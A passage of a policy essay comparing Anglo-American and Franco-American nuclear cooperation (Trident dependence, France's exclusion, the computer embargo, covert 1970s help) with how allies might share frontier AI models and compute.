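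Cummings's £100 billion is an estimate of what Britain would pay to leave the arrangement now, after sixty years without a missile industry. It does not show whether the arrangement has saved money overall, because nobody can say with much confidence what Britain would have paid to keep Blue Streak and develop its successors. American supply almost certainly saved Britain money in the 1960s, but each later decade of savings made the arrangement more expensive to leave.

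### Influence and freedom of action

Supporters of the arrangement say it also gave Britain influence. Kwong writes that the links between the two programmes have kept Washington engaged in the most important parts of British security. Opponents say a government that relies on American missiles can't risk quarrelling with the United States. Both claims look weaker in cases where the two governments have disagreed.

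In the 1960s Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam, although President Lyndon Johnson wanted them. Britain still received its Polaris missiles. American help with warheads declined from about 1965, during the war, but British officials attributed the decline to Britain's own pause in testing.

In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, despite Thatcher's objections. Britain and the United States had agreed the Trident II deal only a year earlier, and Thatcher and President Ronald Reagan were close. Whatever influence Britain had gained from nuclear cooperation was not enough to stop an operation the Americans had decided on.

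The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the critics' case better, because Britain joined the war while France opposed it. But Australia and Poland also sent troops, and neither had nuclear weapons. Tony Blair had several reasons to support the war, and it is hard to show that Trident was an important one.

The latest test came in 2026, when Britain refused to let the United States use British bases in the opening stages of its campaign with Israel against Iran, according to Council on Geostrategy's *Burden sharing*. Britain later allowed limited use. Samuel McIlhagga (2026), in *What replaces the special relationship?*, describes a leaked Pentagon email that suggested punishing Britain by reviewing American diplomatic support for it over the Falkland Islands. British military and intelligence chiefs said throughout that the two countries' forces were still working together seamlessly.

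So Britain could refuse a request that mattered to Washington, and the punishment that leaked concerned the Falklands, not Trident. This is good evidence against the claim that dependence leaves Britain no choice, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that ministers sometimes avoid a quarrel because they worry about the missile supply. Such decisions leave few traces because governments rarely disclose the policies they were afraid to try.

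These disputes have weakened the case for influence. Britain's clearest success was Nassau, where it won the means to remain a nuclear power but did not change American policy on anything else. More recently, *Making the U.S.-UK Special Relationship Fit for Purpose*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the wider partnership has become less relevant to policymakers, especially in Washington.

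### Doubts about the supplier, 2025–2026

Around 2015 Malcolm Chalmers of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said he saw "no prospect" of America cutting off supply, an act so hostile that it would throw the wider alliance into question. The Economist's *Does Britain's nuclear deterrent have a Trump-shaped problem?* (February 2025) quoted him and added that those had been different times. His reasoning was sound, but it assumed an American government that wanted to preserve the alliance.

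A month later Chatham House concluded that continued reliance on the United States looked risky, though it advised Britain to stay close to Washington for the time being. In March 2026 Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, told the House of Commons that Britain had to choose between leasing new American missiles on the president's terms and building its own. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replied that Davey did not know how much his plan would cost or how it would work. His objection was fair, but the government had not offered its own plan for what Britain would do if American supply were cut off.

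In an article addressed to Americans that June, Kwong argued that Washington also gains from the relationship and would lose if it ended. Britain pays billions of dollars towards Trident. Its scientists review the work of the American laboratories, and John Walker, a former British arms control official, told The Economist that a British opinion was especially welcome when Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed. A second country that can decide to use nuclear weapons also complicates Russian planning. And if the relationship broke down, Britain would probably restrict or end American use of bases such as Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, both of which mattered in the Iran conflict.

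Most of these benefits are real, but the United States would be slow to miss them. American laboratories would manage without British reviewers, and the payments are small beside the American defence budget. Losing the bases, however, would hurt at once, and Washington's anger over Iran suggests that it values them highly. They may be Britain's best protection against a cut-off, but they were never part of the nuclear bargain, and threatening to withhold them would put the rest of the alliance at risk. Kwong herself accepts that Britain may gain more than the United States. She gives good reasons for a sensible American government to keep supplying Britain, but they do not guarantee that it will.

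Britain has so far spent mainly on the parts of its nuclear force that it already controls. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced £8.4 billion for nuclear submarines (10 Downing Street, *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode*, 2026). The new Dreadnought submarines will still carry Trident. Some analysts think that is good enough for now. Lawrence Freedman argues in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that British and French forces can deter the worst threats without significant changes, and that people too often judge them against the most dire scenarios.

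Others have considered European partners for Britain. James Cameron (2026), in *How Feasible Is a European Nuclear Deterrent Without Washington?*, returned to his 2025 proposal for an Anglo-French nuclear force. After newspaper reports in August about German money for the British deterrent, RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation* warned that direct funding would create more problems than it solved. Chatham House suggests that French missiles might be quicker to obtain than British ones, if they could work in British submarines. But Britain would then depend on French politics, and Marine Le Pen strongly opposes sharing the French deterrent.

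Britain has considered a French supplier before. The Spectator Australia, drawing on work by the historian James Jinks, reports that Britain ran a secret effort from 1976 to 1994 to obtain a new air-launched missile with either the United States or France. In 1990 France offered to share a warhead design for such a missile. Britain declined, but kept the idea in reserve as "one we might revert to later".

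## France's exclusion and its consequences

Dulles warned in October 1957 that the other allies would need reassurance if the United States drew closer to Britain. France needed more reassurance than most, because it was already building a bomb when Congress passed the 1958 law and got very little from it.

### Why France did not qualify

In July 1958 France plainly failed the substantial progress test, because it had not yet exploded a nuclear device. It exploded its first in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. The bomb was about four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Pierre Billaud, a physicist who coordinated its preparation and described the French programme in a 2008 article with Venance Journé. After that, the legal test was a weaker obstacle, because a US president who wanted to help France could have argued that it qualified.

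The Americans had other reasons to refuse. They had worried about French nuclear work since 1946, when the Manhattan Project's intelligence section wrote a series of reports on it, according to the National Security Archive (2006). The first head of French atomic research, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist. The French government dismissed him in April 1950 and gradually removed other communists and sympathisers, as Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* recounts. That dealt with the most obvious security risk eight years before Congress changed the law. But French governments kept falling, and in May 1958 the war in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic.

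In 1962 the Kennedy administration announced that it would sell France a nuclear-powered submarine, without missiles, for $63 million. TIME reported that Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, opposed giving nuclear secrets to countries with unstable politics and doubtful security. Eisenhower's 1958 promise of a submarine to France had also met opposition in Congress, and France never received one.

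Under a 1959 agreement, the United States did supply France with enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. But France had to design the reactor itself, whereas Britain had bought a complete reactor and the technology to build more.

In June 1964 France asked for another 63 kilograms of uranium fuel, and months later Washington still had not answered. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk urged the White House to approve the request quickly. He accepted that the uranium was of marginal importance to the French programme, but argued that refusing it would look like breaking a promise made in good faith and would suggest that the United States no longer thought France was contributing to the common defence.

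American officials also wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. If they helped France, they would find it harder to refuse West Germany. There was also a risk that France would supply nuclear technology to other countries. Soutou writes in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire* that the Israeli bomb certainly owes much to France, and the Pakistani one probably does.

That record seems to justify American caution, but it also shows a drawback of excluding France. Britain needed American consent to pass on anything it had learned from the United States. France had received little and so had promised little, which left Washington with few ways to restrain French nuclear exports.

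### De Gaulle's proposal and the break with NATO

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, a month before the United States and Britain signed their agreement. On 17 September he sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum proposing a directorate of the United States, Britain and France. The three countries would make joint decisions on political questions affecting world security and draw up strategic plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons. This would in effect have given France a veto over American use of the bomb, like the one Britain had given up in 1948.

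Eisenhower declined in October. He said the United States could not let the rest of its allies think others were making basic decisions for them. Dulles had made a similar argument about Britain a year earlier, but Congress still created a two-country arrangement.

De Gaulle had warned that French cooperation in NATO would depend on the answer. In March 1959 he took the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's planned wartime command. He also refused American nuclear weapons on French soil unless France controlled them, so the United States moved its nuclear-armed aircraft from France to Britain and West Germany.

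After the Nassau meeting in December 1962, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's. De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963. He pointed out that France had no submarines to carry the missiles and no suitable warheads, and said he would not place French weapons in a multilateral force. The offer was worth much less to France than to Britain, which already had American help with both reactors and warheads.

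At the same press conference, de Gaulle vetoed British entry to the European Economic Community. Most of his stated reasons were economic. He said Britain traded with the whole world and imported cheap food, so it would not fit into a community built around continental farming and industry. But he also warned that British entry would eventually turn the Community into a larger Atlantic grouping under American leadership. Britain's recent agreement at Nassau to rely on American missiles for decades gave him a fresh example, but he very likely held this concern already.

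De Gaulle made the final break on 7 March 1966, when he wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command and that allied troops and headquarters would have to leave France. *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* records that he also wrote warmly about the alliance and said France expected to remain a party to the treaty.

Washington had given France less nuclear access than Britain in 1958, and this move by de Gaulle cost France some of what it still had. According to Billaud, French commanders expected to lose the short-range nuclear weapons that the United States made available to NATO members, and had to give priority to replacing them. France's own short-range missile, Pluton, did not enter service until 1974.

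### The computer embargo

The United States also limited the computers that French weapons designers could buy. Designers used computers to calculate how a weapon would behave before they built and tested it, and by the early 1960s American companies made the most powerful machines. These limits are probably the closest historical parallel to today's export controls on AI chips, although neither Billaud nor the computer historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn draws the comparison.

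The policy behind the embargo was the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, issued on 20 April. Under it, the United States opposed nuclear forces in additional countries unless those forces were assigned to NATO, followed NATO's targeting plans and served only the alliance except when "supreme national interests were at stake". These were very nearly the Nassau terms, which a British government could meet but de Gaulle had already refused.

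The memorandum therefore told American agencies not to help France develop nuclear warheads or long-range means of delivering them. It covered the following:

- exchanges of information between governments
- sales of equipment
- joint research
- dealings between private companies, directly or through a third party

Agencies had to block such help if it was likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French programme, or if it would identify the United States as a major supplier. Other cooperation was to continue. Rusk later wrote that officials should take equally great pains not to deny France things that would not help its nuclear force.

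Computers were difficult to classify under these rules because people could use the same machine to design a warhead or a power station. In 1964 two American companies, Control Data and IBM, announced much more powerful models, which interested the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). Two computer sales to France were awaiting a decision when Rusk wrote about the uranium. He thought the main question was whether blocking the sales would hold the French programme back enough to justify interfering with private trade. He called the matter "a complex and difficult one" and made no recommendation.

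Washington refused to license the export of the Control Data 6600 computer to France in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013). Other French accounts date the refusal to May 1966, when the quarrel over NATO had worsened relations.

France and the United States reached a compromise in October 1966, in an exchange of letters between Michel Debré, the French finance minister, and Henry Fowler, the US Treasury Secretary. The civil side of France's atomic energy commission (CEA) could buy large American computers, and it got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360-91 in 1968. The US embargo on these computers continued for the CEA's military division, which designed France's nuclear weapons.

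Fowler had defended it partly on legal grounds. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to take part in other countries' above-ground nuclear tests, which France was still conducting. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975), the American officials Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw "little basis" for reading the treaty as a ban on selling computers. They thought Fowler had really relied on the 1964 policy.

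The October 1966 compromise depended on who used the computer, but the civil and military users belonged to the same organisation. American inspectors could see where a computer was far more easily than they could tell whose calculations it was running. That made the compromise politically convenient but probably hard to enforce.

### What the embargo delayed

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. Britain had taken less than five years and China less than three. The evidence that the embargo caused some of the difference is thin.

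Billaud directed Limeil, the centre near Paris where the French designed their weapons, from 1962 to 1966. He wrote that his scientists already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, which their American predecessors in the late 1940s had lacked. In June 1965 the head of the group working on fusion wanted all of Limeil's computing power for a new program. Billaud refused, because other work needed the machines and because he thought the group was missing an idea rather than a better calculation. The quarrel ended when Billaud removed him.

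The idea came from Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, in April 1967, six months before even the civil side of the CEA received its Control Data 6600.

Billaud mainly blames French ministers for the delay. The Defence Ministry refused to fund work on hydrogen bombs because it wanted simpler weapons first and was worried about the cost. De Gaulle accepted this until he realised that China might overtake France. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968, and Billaud lost his post soon afterwards. Billaud had reason to resent the politicians, so his account may be too hard on them. But he does not blame the embargo, which would have been a convenient excuse for his own laboratory.

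The embargo may have mattered more later, when designers were refining their weapons. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Kissinger considered what would happen if the United States refused to sell the French weapons programme a newer computer, the Control Data 7600. He wrote that the French would have to improvise by combining less powerful American computers they already owned, which might slow them "somewhat" but would not stop them. Kissinger was arguing for the sale, but his judgment fits what had happened in the 1960s.

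### Plan Calcul

The French government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in July 1966. The American refusal helped to persuade ministers, but they also resented the American company General Electric's takeover in 1964 of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. French officials were studying the industry's weakness by 1965, so some kind of programme would have been likely even if Washington had granted the licence.

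The plan set up a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and a government office to direct it. CII mostly made medium-sized computers for business and administration. If the plan's purpose had been to replace the computers the Americans were withholding, CII should have concentrated on very large scientific machines. According to Mounier-Kuhn, plans for a large computer, the P4, stayed very vague. One of CII's more powerful models, the Iris 80, was roughly comparable to an IBM 360-60, and much less powerful than the machines at the centre of the embargo.

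France meanwhile kept buying American computers. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. It had seven computers from Control Data's 6000 series, which included the 6600. The embargo had kept certain machines from one division of one agency, but most French users could buy what they wanted.

CII never became a strong commercial competitor. The government had hoped to help a private industry stand on its own, but *Plan Calcul* (2022) argues from the programme's archives that the government ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in Unidata, a European venture. Two years later the French government abandoned Unidata and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company that General Electric had bought.

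The plan created a public research institute for computing, now called Inria, which is still one of the main centres of its kind in Europe. The merged company eventually became Bull, which later supplied computers to France's weapons designers. France ended nuclear testing in January 1996 and now relies on simulation to check its warheads. According to a CEA history (2025), the CEA's military division installed a Bull computer in 2005 and another, more than sixteen times as fast, in 2010.

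France eventually got French computers for its weapons programme, about forty years after the American refusal. Plan Calcul probably deserves little of the credit, because Bull changed owners and France changed governments several times in between.

### British offers and the hint of 1967

France could also have turned to Britain, which had tested hydrogen bombs and badly wanted to join the European Economic Community. Macmillan tried to use the prospect of nuclear cooperation to win French support for British entry. On 2 January 1963, twelve days before the French veto, London sent its ambassador in Paris a top secret telegram authorising him to say that Britain would "definitely be willing to consider" such cooperation. *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (Macintyre, 1994) reported this when the papers became public.

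Macmillan had little nuclear knowledge to offer France that was clearly Britain's own. The third-party consent rule covered whatever Britain had learned from the Americans, and by 1963 British designers had been working with American designs for more than four years.

Harold Wilson and Edward Heath also tried to reach a nuclear understanding with France that would help Britain join the European Community. The historian Kris Stoddart finds that Britain's relationship with the United States hampered all three prime ministers. Britain joined in 1973 without a nuclear agreement.

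A British scientist may nevertheless have helped France with its hydrogen bomb. According to Billaud, this was Sir William Cook, formerly of the British hydrogen bomb programme. At embassy parties in early 1967, Cook hinted to André Thoulouze, the French military attaché in London, that the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September Thoulouze came to Paris with brief technical information from Cook. It matched Carayol's proposal, which French managers had neglected since April. Two days later they redirected the following summer's tests towards Carayol's design. They also planned a spare device in case the British had misled them.

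Billaud did not attend the first meeting and relied on the account of a colleague who did. He thinks the information saved France only a month or two, because the managers had already agreed at a conference in early September to add Carayol's design to the test programme. He may have wanted to protect his colleagues' credit, but the dates support his estimate. He says that without Carayol's paper, the French would have struggled to understand the hint and might have suspected a trick.

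Alain Peyrefitte, the minister who had pressed the scientists for results, instead credited the breakthrough to Robert Dautray, a physicist he had placed in the programme, and Dautray also claimed credit in his memoirs. Billaud says Dautray contributed nothing significant. In 1996 the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* published an article on how the French had "stolen" the secret. Billaud had told its reporter that the British source approached France, and he later named Cook in print to correct the story.

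Cook's motive is also unclear. Billaud writes, based on what French participants told him, that there is "almost no doubt" Cook acted with his government's approval, to win French support for British membership of the Community. A review of André Bendjebbar's history of the French bomb, *Histoire secrète de la bombe atomique française* (2003), gives this theory some support, as it mentions a British proposal to trade technical help for entry. But according to one of his ministers, de Gaulle was astonished when he learned of the information, so nobody seems to have made any such bargain clear to him. He vetoed British entry again that November.

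If the British government did approve the hint, it took a real risk with Washington. Cook could have argued that the idea was British, since Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb before it saw any American designs, but the 1958 agreement gave him no way to prove it.

### Secret American help in the 1970s

American policy towards France began to change under President Richard Nixon. In *The Covert French Connection*, a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*, the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the Americans had helped the French through "negative guidance". French scientists explained what they were trying to do, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This saved the French time without giving them American designs, which the law still protected.

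Ullman relied heavily on interviews. In 2011 William Burr of the National Security Archive published more than fifty declassified documents that supported the outline of Ullman's account and showed that US help began earlier than historians had thought (History News Network, *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance*, 2011). The French analyst Bruno Tertrais read them as showing that Nixon decided to help in 1970 (Tertrais, *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, 2011).

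The first help was narrow. In early 1973 Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, passed on Nixon's permission for assistance in four areas:

- information about machines that simulate the effects of nuclear explosions
- the sale of small machines of this kind
- ways to protect missiles, their silos and their re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, against such effects
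- intelligence on Soviet missile defences

By the end of 1974 there were also talks on nuclear safety. *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974) summarised them for the Secretary of Defense, along with possible ways to expand the help.

President Gerald Ford approved new instructions in June 1975. A memorandum that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote for Kissinger that September shows how awkward the programme had become. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French missile materials about nine months earlier, hoping for permission to expose them to a nuclear explosion in Nevada. White House staff were worried about the Atomic Energy Act and now recommended testing the samples without telling the French, although they expected that some "overenthusiastic" Pentagon official might pass on the results anyway. The French wanted a cover story for the meetings, but nobody could think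 of a convincing one because everyone involved worked on strategic missiles.

The Atomic Energy Act still limited what the United States could share with France. When a French official named Conze asked about several requests that November, Sonnenfeldt told him that the Act did not allow the Americans to help design one part of a nuclear weapon, according to a summary in a University of Maryland archive.

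The computer embargo also continued after relations had improved. France ordered the Control Data 7600 for weapons design after Kissinger indicated that he would be sympathetic. IBM protested when it heard about the order, because officials had been telling it not to pursue such sales. Licensing officials then held up the application because the 1964 and 1966 rules were still in force and nobody had told them to act differently.

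Lodal and Sonnenfeldt suggested approving one large computer and letting France choose the maker, which would satisfy IBM. Kissinger rejected this in 1975, but in the spring of 1976 he advised Ford to make an exception, partly because he hoped France would help tighten the rules on nuclear exports. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

Burr said it was unclear how much France gained from the programme overall, because French records remained closed. But he told Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that the French must have seen some benefit because they "kept asking for more."

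As with Britain, the United States changed its mind after France had built a force without American designs, deciding that France might as well have a better one. Kissinger made this argument about the computer in 1976, writing that the French programme was now so advanced that he doubted what a refusal would achieve. Unlike Britain, which had a treaty, France got its help in secret, in small pieces and at the president's discretion.

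### How much did exclusion cause?

France's bomb programme began before the Mutual Defence Agreement, so the United States' decision to share designs only with Britain did not cause it. France signed the contract for the prototype of its first nuclear bomber in April 1957. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard decided on 11 April 1958 to test a nuclear device, almost three months before the agreement and before de Gaulle returned to power.

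The McMahon Act had been in force since 1946, and Britain had broken its wartime promise to share with France, so French leaders had learned well before 1958 that they could not count on help. This may have strengthened their wish for a bomb, but they also wanted the same rank as Britain, and they would have wanted it even if their allies had shared a good deal with them.

Exclusion had a clearer effect on how France built its force. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the United States refused France an inertial guidance system for missiles in 1958 and 1959. France's lack of experience with missiles was one reason it began with bombers. *Unfit for purpose* (Pelopidas and Philippe, 2020) describes how the French armed forces minister cancelled a larger bomber in August 1959, partly because it might have needed American engines. France built a smaller one that could not reach the Soviet Union and return.

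The United States sold France twelve tanker aircraft to refuel its bombers. France's first land-based missiles also used guidance equipment that relied on American patents and know-how. Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the French force was neither independent nor credible until 1974 at the earliest, and calculate that even with the tankers the bombers could not have reached Moscow. Their standard for credibility is demanding, and some strategists thought that even a small chance of a French strike would deter an attack. But the American help is well documented, so France was never completely excluded.

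The break with NATO is harder to trace to the 1958 agreement. De Gaulle's memorandum came only eleven weeks after it, and Britain's example surely bothered him. But he wanted a say in when the United States used its weapons, which the agreement did not give Britain. If the United States had offered France the British terms in 1958, France would have had better warheads, but de Gaulle would still have objected to having no say over the American ones.

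His later remarks support this. In 1963 he told Peyrefitte that the French force was "the starter", meaning France could use it to draw the United States into a war to defend Europe. His ambassador in Washington had described its purpose in similar terms a year earlier. The force was a way to influence an American decision in which France had no formal part, and France would still have needed it even if its allies had shared more designs. De Gaulle also distrusted integrated commands on principle, so he would probably have left NATO's anyway, though perhaps later or with less bitterness.

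Kennedy's offer to France after Nassau is the closest thing to a test of whether de Gaulle would have accepted American nuclear help. De Gaulle refused it, but the offer was less useful to France than to Britain, so his refusal does not prove that he would have rejected every offer. A package that included warhead help and a reactor would have tempted his scientists and his finance ministry. But it would also have made the French force depend on American supply, and he had just seen the United States cancel Skybolt, the missile Britain was relying on.

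The computer embargo probably did the most by itself to change French policy, although the General Electric purchase had already alarmed Paris. The embargo added urgency and gave supporters of a national industry a strong example to use against their opponents.

### Britain and France since 2010

Britain and France began formal nuclear cooperation on 2 November 2010, when they signed two defence treaties at Lancaster House in London. In the one on nuclear weapons, which the French call Teutates, they agreed to share a laboratory at Valduc in Burgundy. They use powerful X-ray machines there to study how weapon materials behave without setting off a nuclear explosion. A related centre at Aldermaston develops the technology.

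Britain and France each carry out their own experiments at Valduc and keep their own results. The arrangement saves both countries money and fits the third-party consent rule, because Britain can share a building with France without showing it a warhead that draws on American designs. If the treaty had required the two countries to design warheads together, Britain would have needed American permission at almost every step.

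On 10 July 2025, Keir Starmer and President Emmanuel Macron went further in the Northwood Declaration. They said their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. They also set up a steering group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, to oversee cooperation on policy, capabilities and operations.

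Neither government gave the other any control over its weapons. Macron had offered in 2020 to let European partners take part in exercises with French nuclear forces, but the decision to use those forces stayed with the French president.

In 2026 Britain and France could coordinate their nuclear forces more easily than they could develop weapons together. Coordinating submarine patrols or what the two governments say in a crisis requires little American information, but joint work on warheads or missiles would soon need American consent.

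## How AI models and compute differ from warhead designs as things to share

Once a British scientist has seen an American warhead design, the United States cannot take the knowledge back. An AI supplier has more choices, because it can let an ally use a model without handing it over.

### What an ally could receive

The table lists seven kinds of access, roughly from least to most sensitive. The order is a judgment, not an official classification, and some of the later rows could reasonably change places.

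| What is shared | Who holds it | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and threat intelligence | Government testers and AI companies | Only future results | Usually modest, though attackers could exploit weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
| Ordinary use of a model over the internet | The company | Yes, at once | Low, because a stolen account gives use of the model but not a copy |
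| Early access for testing | The company | Yes, but testers keep what they learned | Moderate, because outsiders learn what an unreleased model can do |
| Use on the ally's own secure servers | The company owns the model, but a copy sits in the ally's building | Only with the ally's help or a technical lock | High, because a thief might get the weights |
| Training methods | The company's staff and records | No | High, because a rival could build better models of its own |
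| Weights | The company | No | Very high, because anyone with enough chips could run the model and remove its safeguards |
| Reserved compute | Owners of chips and data centres | Yes, if the chips are in the supplier's country | Little to leak, but someone else could use the chips |

Test results are the easiest thing to share widely. In *Allies and partners*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) argue that the United States and Britain should give other countries the results of their regular tests of advanced AI. They also want allies to exchange information on AI risks in real time, and suggest using intelligence partnerships such as the Five Eyes, which links the two countries with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These exchanges would resemble the joint working groups but could include far more countries.

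Ordinary use over the internet needs no treaty. For many years American officials did not treat it as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that they let companies give foreigners use of commercial software on an American server as long as the users could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. But this is the easiest kind of access to cut off. Scott and Pan report that allies fear an American "kill switch". Later that month a US directive led the AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

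A copy of the model on the ally's own servers protects the ally much better against a cut-off. Like the Trident missiles aboard a British submarine, it would keep working after a quarrel, until it became too old to be useful. But the supplier would have to trust the ally's security, and Congress refused to trust Britain's for more than a decade.

Training methods are the closest thing in AI to a warhead design. People can share them in conversation, and they may stay useful for several generations of models, so a company might guard them more closely than the weights of a model it is about to replace. They are also most useful to a recipient that already has good researchers, just as Sir William Cook's hint to the French in 1967 helped mainly because a French engineer had already had the same idea.

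Reserved compute, by contrast, is sensitive because nobody else can use the chips in a data centre while an ally is using them. The chips themselves hold few secrets that matter to an ally.

### How models differ from nuclear secrets

The US government owned the warhead designs it agreed to share in 1958, but private companies own the leading AI models, so an ally needs a willing company as well as a willing government. The nearest nuclear precedent is the submarine reactor, which Westinghouse sold to Britain with official permission. Private ownership probably makes ordinary access easier to get, because companies want customers abroad, but it makes weights and training methods harder to get, because they are a company's main advantage over competitors. The US government can forbid a company to share them much more easily than it can promise an ally that the company will.

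Weights are also much easier to copy than anything in the nuclear trade except information. When Britain sent plutonium to the United States, it gave up that material. A company that sends weights to an ally keeps its own copy, and a thief could make another in transit. Spies can copy a warhead design too, as Klaus Fuchs showed, but a country with a stolen design still needs nuclear material, factories and years of work, while someone with stolen weights needs only the chips to run them.

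Companies have not always protected model weights well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a RAND scale with five levels of security and says that no AI company had reached even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An American official worried about Britain's ability to protect weights would have had reason to worry first about American companies.

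Models go out of date quickly. In September 2024 Belfield listed GPT-5 and Claude 4 among future frontier models. By June 2026 the models Washington restricted were already Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain's current warhead, by contrast, derives from a decades-old American one. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore has the best model only briefly, although an old model that can help attack computer networks stays dangerous until defences improve.

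The same speed gives the supplier more power over its allies. It can put pressure on an ally by withholding the next model, without having to take back the one it already shared. Tritium is a better nuclear comparison here than a warhead design, because Britain has to keep replacing it.

Civilians and soldiers use the same AI models. The 1958 agreement allows only defence uses, but an equivalent limit on a general-purpose model would be very hard to define. Few people outside the weapons programmes would notice if the nuclear exchanges stopped, whereas if the United States withheld a frontier model from an ally because of its military uses, it would also deny the model to that country's hospitals, banks and universities. American officials faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1960s, when France wanted American computers.

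An excluded ally can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, and recommends that countries such as Japan and South Korea keep open-weight models as a fallback in case they lose access to American ones. France had no such fallback in 1958, because no government was publishing hydrogen bomb designs almost as good as the American ones.

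The fallback has limits. Brookings notes that regulators may not accept Chinese control of systems inside hospitals or electricity grids. Running an open-weight model at scale also takes many chips, and the best are American designs. Still, withholding a model deprives an ally only of the difference between that model and the best open one. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) treats the size of that gap as one of the signs governments should watch when deciding which AI partnerships to pursue.

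### Why compute is more like enriched uranium

Compute has more in common with nuclear material than models do. Belfield notes that it is physical, scarce and expensive, and proposes governing it through several institutions modelled on nuclear ones. Inspectors can count chips, and customs officers can stop shipments of them. Very few companies make chips. Belfield found that each of the nuclear-related goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control body, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

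An ally must also keep buying chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A country with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to train anything near the frontier. Even Japan's Noetra project, which is meant to build national strength in AI for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A warhead design needs no such resupply, and Britain kept the knowledge it needed after adapting the Mark 28 once.

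The comparison with uranium has at least four weaknesses:

- **No single country controls the supply.** The United States could enrich uranium by itself. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from a Dutch research institute, describes a chain that combines American chip design with Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.
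- **People can use chips from another continent.** A submarine needs its uranium on board, but a British laboratory can rent chips in Texas, and so can a Chinese company.
- **Stockpiles lose value.** Britain could store enough enriched uranium to fuel its submarines for decades. Chips bought that far ahead would be useless long before anyone needed them.
- **A chip has no grade that reveals its purpose.** Uranium for British submarines is far more enriched than ordinary power stations need. The same AI chip can recommend films or train a model for cyberattacks.

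Belfield's argument also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. If researchers found much more efficient training methods, governments would learn less from counting chips and gain less from withholding them.

### The American ranking of countries for chips

The United States came closest to formally ranking countries in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted them into three broad groups. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that 18 "key allies and partners" would face no restrictions on buying chips. Most other countries could buy chips up to a cap, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would generally get none.

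The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, names the 18 countries in its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but leave out some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

For the top group, the White House looked for strong protection of technology and an industry aligned with American interests, rather than the substantial progress required in 1958. None of the 18 countries needed to have built a frontier model, so the rule did not reward a country for developing one alone. France, which had failed the 1958 test, was in the same group as Britain.

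Countries in the middle group could each buy the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Their governments could double this cap by agreeing to align their export controls and technology security with American policy. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the basic cap for its country.

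The rule also had a form of third-party consent. A buyer in one of the 18 countries had to promise not to pass its chips to companies from outside the group without American permission, and it could not rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

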